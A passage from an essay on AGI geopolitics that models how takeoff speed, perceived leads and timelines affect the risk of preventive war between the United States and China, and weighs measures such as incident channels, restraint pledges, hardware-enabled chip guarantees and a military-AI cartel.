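A better test would repeat the same scenario many times and change one thing, such as whether players believe that AGI is decisive or whether their own nuclear forces are secure. If the true attack rates were 10% under one condition and 30% under the other, organisers would need about 60 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. RAND's programme is probably large enough to do this. The most useful results would come from serving officials and officers, and from games that continued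 for several turns after one side had AGI.

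## How timelines, takeoff speed and perceived leads change the size and date of a peak

Participants in RAND's exercise took dangerous options more seriously when they thought the first country to get AGI would keep its advantage. Burdette and Demelash think preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

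### What the RAND framework predicts

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, quotes the framework's four variables: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well each method of attack would work, the costs of each method, and whether conflict with the rival is coming anyway. That conflict could be a war, or excessive demands from the rival once it is stronger.

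The earlier formula for attacking or waiting includes versions of the other variables but leaves out the expectation that conflict is coming anyway, which can matter a great deal. In the earlier illustration, leaders ordered a strike on data centres once they thought domination was more than 60% likely. If they also thought that waiting carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, half the risk they attached to the strike, the threshold would fall to 30%. Two governments with the same view of AI could therefore behave very differently if only one of them already expected a war over Taiwan.

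Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's essay series, describes a future that meets all of these conditions. In its forecast, growth could reach tens of per cent a year, and within a decade at most the leaders' economies would be far larger than the rest. If two equal economies grew at 30% and 3% a year, one would be about 60% larger than the other after two years and ten times as large after ten. A rival that expected this would see its position worsen every year, but it would still be a serious opponent for the first few years.

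The same conditions explain why Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely. Leaders would have to believe that AGI would shift power decisively and irrevocably, that the shift would leave them at the mercy of enemies set on destroying them, that force could prevent it, and that the fighting would not grow into a general war just as ruinous. If each belief had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance that leaders held all four would be about 6%. But the beliefs are probably correlated, because a government frightened enough to hold one would more easily accept the others. If the first had a 50% chance and each of the others had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 26%.

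Slow adoption would also reduce the danger. As Clark explains the argument, if AI spreads gradually through economies and armed forces, governments that are behind can expect to catch up and have less reason to fight. He concludes that the risk depends largely on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is near and will change everything. Warnings that persuade leaders to prepare for AGI may therefore also make them more willing to attack.

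The finding about monopolies counts against a peak during the approach. If AGI transforms military power as soon as it exists, a war to preserve a monopoly on it would start after the approach had ended, but if AGI takes years to change what armed forces can do, the war could still fall in the last part of the approach. The finding is plausible because a state that already has AGI knows what it can do and might use it to attack more easily, while a state that is behind has to guess. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, applies the comparison to preventive attacks rather than to war. A government might carry out an attack, such as sabotage, without expecting a war to follow.

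Patell and Guest place this work at the low end of published views on the chance of preventive conflict and *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end. The two largely agree on what view of AGI would make an attack tempting, and differ more over how many leaders would come to hold that view, and how soon.

### A long approach or a short one

Kreps and Brundage, who both wrote chapters in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, disagree about whether a short approach to AGI is safer than a long one. Kreps attributes the risk to ambiguity, so she thinks an approach of 15 to 30 years would give states decades to misjudge one another. She also expects systems with some of AGI's abilities, such as autonomous agents, to cause confusion well before AGI exists.

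Brundage thinks speed is the danger. He notes that three leading AI companies say in their safety policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do. Companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but outside testers now often get only days or weeks with one. He expects governments under similar pressure to hand more military decisions to machines. Automated systems could then react to one another so quickly that serious fighting would begin before people could step in. He calls this a flash war, after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

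He also thinks rapid progress weakens the usual reasons for expecting leaders to hold back. AI could transform the strategic balance within weeks or months, and a government that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces might attack on incomplete information.

Kreps sees the uncertain early years of the Cold War as a warning, while Brundage emphasises that stability came only after a long period in which the superpowers developed their ideas about deterrence and invested in diplomacy. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. The history supports both writers, because the superpowers went through repeated crises in those years and also learned how to manage them. A two-year approach to transformative AI would leave less time for crises, but also less time to learn.

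Kreps wants speed to be accompanied by openness, which would come from published test results, the amount of computing power each developer uses, and similar signs. Brundage partly supports her, since he expects companies and countries to be able to estimate one another's computing power. But Kreps admits that a state that opens up while its rival hides may be at a disadvantage, so secrecy becomes more tempting as the race gets faster and closer. Her argument is strongest if states agree on openness before they accelerate, but races do not usually develop in that order.

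### What forecasters expect

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave AI a 10% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2027, the year in Brundage's forecast, and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, say that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. Kreps assumes AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which means 2040 to 2055 if counted from 2025.

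These dates differ partly because the forecasters are predicting different things. Brundage takes no position on robots and expects people to keep some jobs long after machines can do them. The 2023 survey's 50% date was 2047, but it was 2116 when the question was when machines could do every human occupation better and more cheaply. A government could find a credible forecast for almost any date it preferred.

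A forecast affects the risk of war only if leaders act on it, and leaders pay attention to early possibilities as well as the most likely date. But the survey's 10% chance by 2027 would not frighten many of them. A government that accepted that figure would have to put the chance of a rival dominating it through AGI by then at 10% or less, which is below even the 15% threshold for a malware attack in the earlier illustration. Brundage's forecast would remove that limit if leaders believed it.

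Leaders can also expect AGI much earlier than it arrives. If several governments decided in 2027 that AGI was two years away and it arrived in 2040, the approach would last thirteen years instead of two. Yearly risk might stay high throughout, or it might fall as officials grew used to failed forecasts. If it fell, it could rise again suddenly when a rival made visible progress.

Longer timelines change the size of a peak as well as its date. They give nuclear powers time to protect their arsenals and other countries time to build chip factories outside Taiwan, both of which could lower the peak. They also give a rising state time to build the sensors and interceptors that threaten those arsenals, so whether the peak is lower or higher depends on which side uses the time better.

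### Takeoffs that are too fast, too slow or in between

Rivals have both a reason to attack and time to do it only at a middle range of takeoff speeds, as Katzke and Futerman's argument implied. Delaney puts that range at months to years.

A simple model with illustrative figures shows how wide this middle range could be. Suppose AI improves at a steady rate during the takeoff, a rival is seven months behind, and the rival needs six months to notice the takeoff, decide to attack and do so. Suppose also that the front-runner can dominate only if its rival still has at least a fifth of the distance to go when the front-runner finishes. A takeoff of less than six months would be too fast to interrupt. In a takeoff of more than 35 months, a seven-month lead would be less than a fifth of the distance, so the front-runner could not dominate and the rival would have little reason to attack. The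 dangerous takeoffs would last between six and 35 months.

Experts think a takeoff in this range is possible. More than half of the participants in the 2023 survey thought there was at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if developers keep scaling AI up without agreeing to slow down. Sceptics reply that even brilliant inventions still have to be procured and produced. If they are right, an intelligence explosion in software could take months while its military effects took years, giving rivals more time to respond.

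The model also assumes that leaders do not worry until the takeoff begins, but Burdette and Demelash's finding concerns what leaders expect in advance. A government that foresaw a takeoff of a few weeks would know it could not wait for proof, so it might attack before the takeoff started. A very fast takeoff would therefore remove the peak only if it surprised leaders. Otherwise the peak would come earlier, when they knew less and were more likely to attack a harmless project.

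### Narrow, wide and unknown leads

Public estimates put China months behind the United States in AI. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was perhaps three to six months behind. Early in 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Such estimates compare released models and reveal little about computing power, where the American lead is larger. Delaney notes that China might not be competitive even with the same models, because it would have less computing power to run them on.

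A lead of a few months gives rivals little reason to attack if it stays small. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would still need two to five years to be able to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival seven months behind would have similar AI long before then, unless the front-runner's lead grew. A narrow lead might worry the front-runner more than its rivals, because the front-runner would have to act quickly to keep its monopoly.

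Leads can grow, though, once AI systems do most AI research. Suppose a front-runner automates its research and makes five months' worth of progress every month, while a rival seven months behind continues at the old rate. By the time the rival automates its own research, the front-runner will have made 35 months' worth of progress. The lead is still seven months on the calendar, so a government looking only at release dates might not notice that the gap in abilities is five times as large. Delaney similarly argues that the gap in abilities matters more than which country reaches superintelligence first.

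A wider lead is more frightening, and in the takeoff model it also widens the range of takeoff lengths that give the rival both a reason and enough time to attack. If the rival is 18 months behind, takeoffs lasting up to 90 months leave it at risk of domination. If it is one month behind, that limit falls to five months, which is less time than it needs to attack, so no takeoff meets both conditions. But a wide lead that has existed for years is less likely to start a war than one that has just opened, because the weaker state has already adjusted its demands to the old balance and only an expected change gives it a new reason to fight.

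Governments may not know which kind of lead they face. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* predicts that this will be harder to tell once companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. This uncertainty can increase fear even if the average estimate of the lead does not change. Suppose leaders think a rival with a one-month lead has a 2% chance of dominating them, one with a seven-month lead 10%, and one with a thirteen-month lead 50%. If they think one month and thirteen months are equally likely, the average lead is still seven months, but the chance of domination is 26% instead of the 10% they would estimate if they knew the lead was seven months. On the earlier figures, a 26% chance would justify an attack with malware but not with missiles.

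Uncertainty could also hold leaders back. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a critic of MAIM, says he thinks intelligence about a rival's AI will be too unreliable to justify a war, and he sees no obvious threshold at which to attack. His argument applies best to missile strikes, which leaders would have to defend in public. A secret operation needs less evidence and may be partly intended to collect more.

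People who study the subject also disagree about how much advantage a lead would give. A reader who had looked into the question replied to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* that a state that developed superintelligence alone would have less than a 10% chance of a decisive advantage, not a better than even chance. Another expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with its military uses appearing too gradually for governments to feel a sudden threat. If governments see it that way, even a wide lead may not produce a peak in risk.

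### The height of the peak and the total risk

Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.3%, and that fear of AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year during a ten-year approach to transformative AI, or 1.5 points during a one-year approach. The short approach has a higher peak yearly risk, 1.8% against 0.5%, but it adds less risk in total, about 1.5 points against 2.

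Kreps and Brundage implicitly differ on this calculation. At 0.2 extra percentage points a year, an approach lasting the 15 to 30 years that Kreps assumes would add 3 to 6 points. But if shortening the approach from ten years to one raised the extra annual risk more than tenfold, to above 2 points, the ten-year approach would be safer. Neither estimates how much the annual risk would rise, and the evidence from games and past crises is too thin to give a figure.

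The share of risk that falls within the approach depends heavily on the years outside it. The table adds up yearly risks for the 74 years from 2027 to 2100. This slightly overstates the chance of a war, because it ignores the possibility that one has already started.

| Approach | Yearly risk in the other years | Total, in percentage points | Share in the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years at 0.5%, from 2027 | 0.3% | 24.2 | 21% |
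| Ten years at 0.5%, from 2027 | 0.05% | 8.2 | 61% |
| One year at 1.8%, in 2027 | 0.3% | 23.7 | 8% |
| One year at 1.8%, in 2027 | 0.05% | 5.5 | 33% |
| Ten years at 0.5%, from 2040 | 0.3% before, 0.05% after | 11.5 | 44% |

The ten-year approach from 2027 is equally dangerous in the first two rows. Its share of total risk rises from 21% to 61% only because later years become safer, as they might if transformative AI made lasting settlements possible. A high share can therefore reflect safer years later in the century. A lasting improvement outside the approach may then prevent less risk than an improvement during it, unlike in the opening example. If later risk falls to 0.05% a year, halving yearly risk prevents 2.5 percentage points in the ten approach years and 1.6 in the other 64. In the last row, a later arrival lowers the share because thirteen ordinary years come first.

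### Where the peak is high, low or absent

The next table combines the takeoff that leaders face with the lead they perceive. I assume that leaders think AGI would be decisive, unless a row gives a different belief, and that yearly risk falls after transformative AI arrives, except in the last row. The ratings follow from the arguments above and are not measurements.

| Takeoff | Perceived lead | Peak in the approach | Why, and when |
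|---|---|---|---|
| Months to years | Wide and growing | High | During the takeoff, while leaders can see the threat and force might still work |
| Months to years | Narrow | Low | Rivals expect to catch up; the front-runner may attack later to keep its monopoly |
| Months to years | Unknown | High if leaders assume the worst, otherwise low | The date depends on intelligence reports more than on the technology |
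| Weeks, and leaders expect it | Wide or unknown | High | Before the takeoff starts, on weak evidence |
| Weeks, and it surprises leaders | Any | Absent | The danger comes at arrival or later |
| Decades | Wide | Low | A small rise lasts many years and may add more risk in total than a short, steep one |
| Decades | Narrow | Absent | Rivals have time to adapt and little reason to fear domination |
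| Any | Any, but leaders trust their nuclear arsenals or doubt that AGI is decisive | Low or absent | Mistakes and a crisis over Taiwan could still raise the risk |
| Any | Any, but yearly risk stays as high after arrival | Absent | Risk rises and does not fall |

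## Measures meant to keep the approach peaceful

An alarmed government is less likely to attack a rival's AI projects if it expects the attack to fail, expects to suffer badly for it, or sees no need for it. Karl Mueller organizes his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues around these possibilities, and calls the matching strategies "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward". Hotlines and similar arrangements can instead keep an attack, or an accident that looks like one, from growing into a war.

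In the earlier formula, leaders attack when q × s × V > e × L. Protection lowers s, the chance that an attack works. Reassurance lowers q, the leaders' estimate of the chance of domination, and sharing the gains from AI lowers V, the harm they expect from domination. Hotlines lower e, the chance that an attack leads to nuclear war. Threats of retaliation give leaders another reason not to attack, which the formula leaves out.

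### Making an attack fail

Mueller's protective measures include concealment, hardening, defences that intercept attacks, and enough spare capacity to recover afterwards. They have to cover chip factories, power lines and individual researchers as well as data centres, and an attacker can pick whichever weak point remains. If a developer spreads its computing over ten equal sites, an attacker must destroy five to halve it, but one piece of malware may be enough if all ten run the same flawed control software.

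The defender has to pay for protection in advance, whether or not an attack comes, and tighter security slows research. Mueller notes that this delay seems worse to those who place more value on getting AGI first. The governments most convinced that AGI is decisive may therefore be the least willing to protect their projects properly. In the United States, private companies would also have to pay much of the bill, and they can resist if they doubt the danger.

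Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy for the United States centers on protection. They want the country to build a more resilient AI industry and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The strategy therefore does not depend on a correct forecast of when AGI will arrive.

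A rival may still see protection as preparation to dominate it. Suppose its leaders put both q and s at 0.5. With the earlier figures for a missile strike on data centres, they attack only if q × s is above 0.3, and here it is 0.25. The front-runner then hardens its sites, which cuts s to 0.4. But the rival's leaders see bunkers around the best AI laboratories and conclude that domination is coming, so q rises to 0.8. The product is now 0.32, so they attack, even though the sites are harder to hit than before. Hardening backfires if it raises q by a larger factor than it lowers s.

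Mueller thinks most protective measures alarm rivals less than this, because they give the defender little offensive power. This argument is convincing for power grids, banks and hospitals, but weaker for the sites that train the most advanced models, since the rival fears the model itself. Weapons that counter a rival's weapons are even harder to present as harmless, as the Soviet reaction to Reagan's missile shield showed. A government could reduce the problem by protecting ordinary services first and hardening its AI sites gradually, so that no single month looks like the rival's last chance to act.

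In Mueller's first strategy, to "preempt" is to strike the rival's means of attack before it can use them. He warns that this could set off a major war between the United States and China.

### Making an attack costly

American and Chinese nuclear arsenals already discourage a large attack, because crippling an AI industry as big as America's would take much more than a few precise raids. Mueller is less confident that they discourage small or deniable attacks. Below some level of damage, nobody would expect a nuclear response, and even the defender's leaders may not know where that level is.

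Retaliating in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race. If the front-runner has 100 units of computing power and its rival has 40, and each destroys half of the other's, the gap shrinks from 60 to 30. The front-runner would have to threaten something else the rival values, and that threat would be less believable because carrying it out would be a bigger step.

Secret attacks are the hardest to punish. In the earlier illustration, leaders used malware once they thought domination was more than 15% likely. If they were sure they would be punished, and the punishment was a tenth as bad as domination, the threshold would rise to 65%. If they thought the victim had only a one-in-five chance of identifying them, the threshold would be 25%. Doubling that chance would raise it to 35%, and so would doubling the punishment, but a harsher punishment is more likely to start a war. Intelligence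 agencies therefore have good reason to get better at tracing attacks, which Mueller calls "unequivocally desirable".

Some ways of making threats believable could endanger civilians. Mueller mentions placing valuable AI sites near civilians so that attacking the sites would be more likely to cause escalation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want remote sites so that an attack would be less likely to escalate.

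### Promising not to dominate

Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought peace on the available terms was worse than a war they would probably lose. Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders reasoning similarly if they faced decisive defeat in the race to AGI. Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could persuade a rival that it would not threaten the rival's survival, even if it gained the power to. They call this restraint, and it does not require the United States to slow down.

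Besides the risk that American intentions change, they point out that a cost that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. This is less of a problem in ordinary diplomacy. Their formal model shows why most gestures of goodwill would fail. Suppose that dominating the rival is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and holding back is worth 0. If the government has already spent 30 on a gesture, it ends up with 70 if it dominates and −30 if it holds back. It still gains 100 by dominating, so the gesture doesn't affect its choice, and it would gladly spend the 30 to keep its rival from attacking in the meantime. A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise works better, but here it would have to be at least 100. Lost reputation would probably be a much smaller penalty, since American voters might not punish a president for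 breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states would have little power left to do so.

Reassuring a rival is easier if it is unsure what will happen. Restraint lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage to dominate. In the earlier example, q was 32%, enough to justify malware. Cutting the rival's estimate from 50% to 20% would lower q to about 13%, just below the malware threshold. The promise of restraint would not have to last forever if the rival expected to catch up.

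Several of Patell and Guest's practical suggestions would use American institutions to make a promise harder to break. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and companies could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes and a say before any first strike. It would have to draft such a law carefully, because one earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a strike with AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition. Rules about such weapons could also persuade a rival that they were close, which would make it think America was more likely to be about to gain a decisive advantage.

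A stronger promise would remove the option of domination altogether, for example through AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons or that always refuse to. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. A model good at general research might still contribute to new weapons indirectly, and blocking all such research would lose much of AI's value. Each model would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. The rival would need proof that every system it knew about had the limits and that no secret systems existed.

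Patell and Guest also discuss more speculative ideas. The United States could house many of its AI chips in another country, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it broke its promise. It could also build weapons that stop working outside a set area, since a weapon can detect its location more easily than it can determine who attacked first. They think Washington would be very unlikely to accept such limits today.

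In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI industries. The pledge is part of a package he calls Resilient Equilibrium, which also includes better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. The investment could also make the pledge less reassuring, because one country's effort to keep up may look to the other like an effort to get ahead.

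### Guarantees built into chips

Limits built into computer hardware could give rivals evidence as well as promises. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, propose attaching a small processor to each AI chip that could prove how the chip had been used and restrict its future use. A secure casing would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Patell and Guest think such chips might one day stop AI systems from acquiring especially threatening abilities, which would lower q.

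Chip designers and manufacturers would have to build these devices, and an international body would have to supervise them. Neither the United States nor China would trust a device that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor for every chip, and that the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in a thousand would give them about a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 0.1% chance of catching a lone compromised device. One such device might be enough to steal a powerful model. Sampling is much better at exposing a secret training project, which needs a great many chips, than at preventing theft. Aarne and Petrie would add other safeguards, such as cameras in the factories and help from national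 intelligence agencies.

Another problem is that chips already in use would lack the device. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and from some date every new chip has the device. Two years later, three quarters of the stock would have it, but the remaining quarter would have as much computing power as the whole stock had when the scheme began. Aarne and Petrie therefore want a register of older chips. Even with a register, a government that suspected its rival of hiding older chips might be as worried as before.

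### A cartel for military AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think ordinary arms control cannot work for AI. Military and civilian systems look almost the same, and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would expose commercial and military secrets. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's conventional forces, but one who can see a leading model's code and training data could learn a great deal.

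They propose an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would agree to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Members could put digital watermarks in military systems or run them on separate hardware. A Cold War example suggests that such separation is possible. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but by the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos while space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could tell them apart.

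The cartel would give access to advanced military AI only to those that follow its rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, does with civilian nuclear technology. Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms, for example, accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

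Clearer boundaries would mainly prevent false alarms, since a government could see that a rival's new drones or data centres were civilian. They would do little to reduce fear of AGI, because a general-purpose system could design weapons without being a weapon itself. Vaynman and Volpe also say the cartel is possible only if the first state to get AGI does not gain a massive advantage that would let it eliminate its adversaries. A government that fears domination thinks this condition is false, so it would have little reason to rely on the cartel's rules.

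### Sharing the gains

A front-runner could also make coming second less bad for its rival. Mueller's options include joint AI development and exchanges of technology between American and Chinese firms. If the rival expected enough of the gains to cut its loss from domination by 30%, the confidence it would need to justify a missile strike in the earlier example would rise from 60% to about 86%.

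The commitment problem applies here too, because a state with a decisive advantage could stop sharing. Mueller thinks rewards work best if they continue over time and depend on good behaviour, but such rewards restrain the recipient more than the giver. If the front-runner shared advanced chips and models, they would help a rival keep pace but would also strengthen it if it attacked. Medicines and cheap energy are safer to share, though they would not protect the rival's independence.

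American chip sales to China already give Chinese leaders slightly less reason to fear an American monopoly on AGI, because each sale makes one slightly less likely.

### Keeping an incident from turning into a war

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical apart from the U.S. government's new term for AI.

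Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a November speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said they were still establishing the dialogue channel. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* adds that a meeting between Trump and Xi planned for a summit in Shenzhen later that month was intended to advance the dialogue.

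The hard part of setting up an AI incident channel is deciding which incidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in the other country. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

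An early warning would lower the chance that the victim blames a foreign government for an accident. In the chain of steps described earlier, halving that chance would halve the risk from the incident, provided the victim believed the warning. But a saboteur could use the same channel to pass off an attack as an accident, so the victim would want technical records as proof, but the company involved would want to keep them secret.

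Leaders may also refuse to talk. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A line between technical staff might work better, because answering it would look less like a political concession.

Advance notice has a better record. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia notify each other at least 24 hours before they launch a long-range ballistic missile. When Russia suspended the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals in 2023, it said it would keep giving this notice. The nearest equivalent for AI might be notice of large cyber exercises or tests of autonomous agents. Notice of a major training run would be riskier, since a frightened rival might conclude that it was running out of time.

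In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports Bessent's account that Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in November 2026, that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. Neither government put the 2026 understanding in a written statement after the talks.

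Such a promise could stop machines from starting a war by reacting to one another before anyone intervened. But a person who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds would still count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, agrees with the idea but warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. A human decision-maker would also offer little protection if AI software wrongly reported incoming missiles, because that person would be acting on the report. Neither side can easily check how the other's command systems work.

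Lowering the chance that an attack turns nuclear can also make attacks more tempting, as the earlier escalation calculation showed. This is a minor concern for a channel that handles runaway software, but it would be a serious one if leaders came to believe that hotlines would let them keep a missile exchange limited.

### Which measures could be ready in time

The table shows how well each measure would work if the approach is short, if it is long, and if AGI is not decisive. The timings are rough judgements.

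| Measure | Who must act | When it could be ready | If the approach lasts decades | If AGI is not decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments, using company reports | Months | Improves with practice | Still helps with accidents |
| Pledges of human control | Nuclear-armed states | Exist in vague form | Weaken as weapons get faster, unless states add detail | Still help |
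| Mutual promise not to attack AI projects | Both governments | Months | New leaders may drop it | Easier to keep |
| Hardening and resilience | Companies, with public money | One to several years | Need constant renewal | Still help against crime, disasters and ordinary war |
| Laws that make restraint credible | US president and Congress | A year or more | Later governments may repeal them | Less necessary |
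| Sharing the gains | Front-runner's government and companies | Trade at once; firm guarantees much later | Builds habits of exchange | Good for trade, less important for peace |
| Cartel for military AI | Leading states and companies | Several years | Has time to take root | Works best |
| Guarantees built into chips | Chipmakers and an international body | Several years, then longer to replace old chips | Probably ready | Expensive for the benefit |

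The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a rough precedent for the timing of the cartel. It formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test and published its first export guidelines in 1978, although its members already had decades of experience with nuclear technology.

Resilience does well on all three tests. In the RAND paper that compares AI competition to a pentathlon, Jackson argues that if AI accidents and disruption become more common, a country that copes well with them could have an advantage in all five contests. A government could therefore justify spending on resilience without deciding whether superintelligence is near.

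Governments cannot pursue every measure in full because some conflict. Mueller points out that a state cannot both protect its AI industry as well as possible and leave it exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce hostility but makes the rival stronger, and the forces needed to carry out threats can frighten the rival. He recommends starting with steps that conflict less: removing obvious weak points, talking to China about shared risks, and not exaggerating what AGI will do for armed forces. The last requires almost no spending, but the US government has limited influence over it because AI companies attract investment by making bold claims.

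If Miles Brundage is right that AI will do almost all computer work by the end of 2027, governments have time for little beyond talks, pledges and basic protection. Those measures deal better with accidents and misread signals than with a rival's fear of domination. Vaynman and Volpe assume that AGI could arrive in the early to mid-2030s. That would leave time for a cartel or for guarantees built into chips, but only if governments started soon. Most governments still show little sign of believing that AGI would be decisive.
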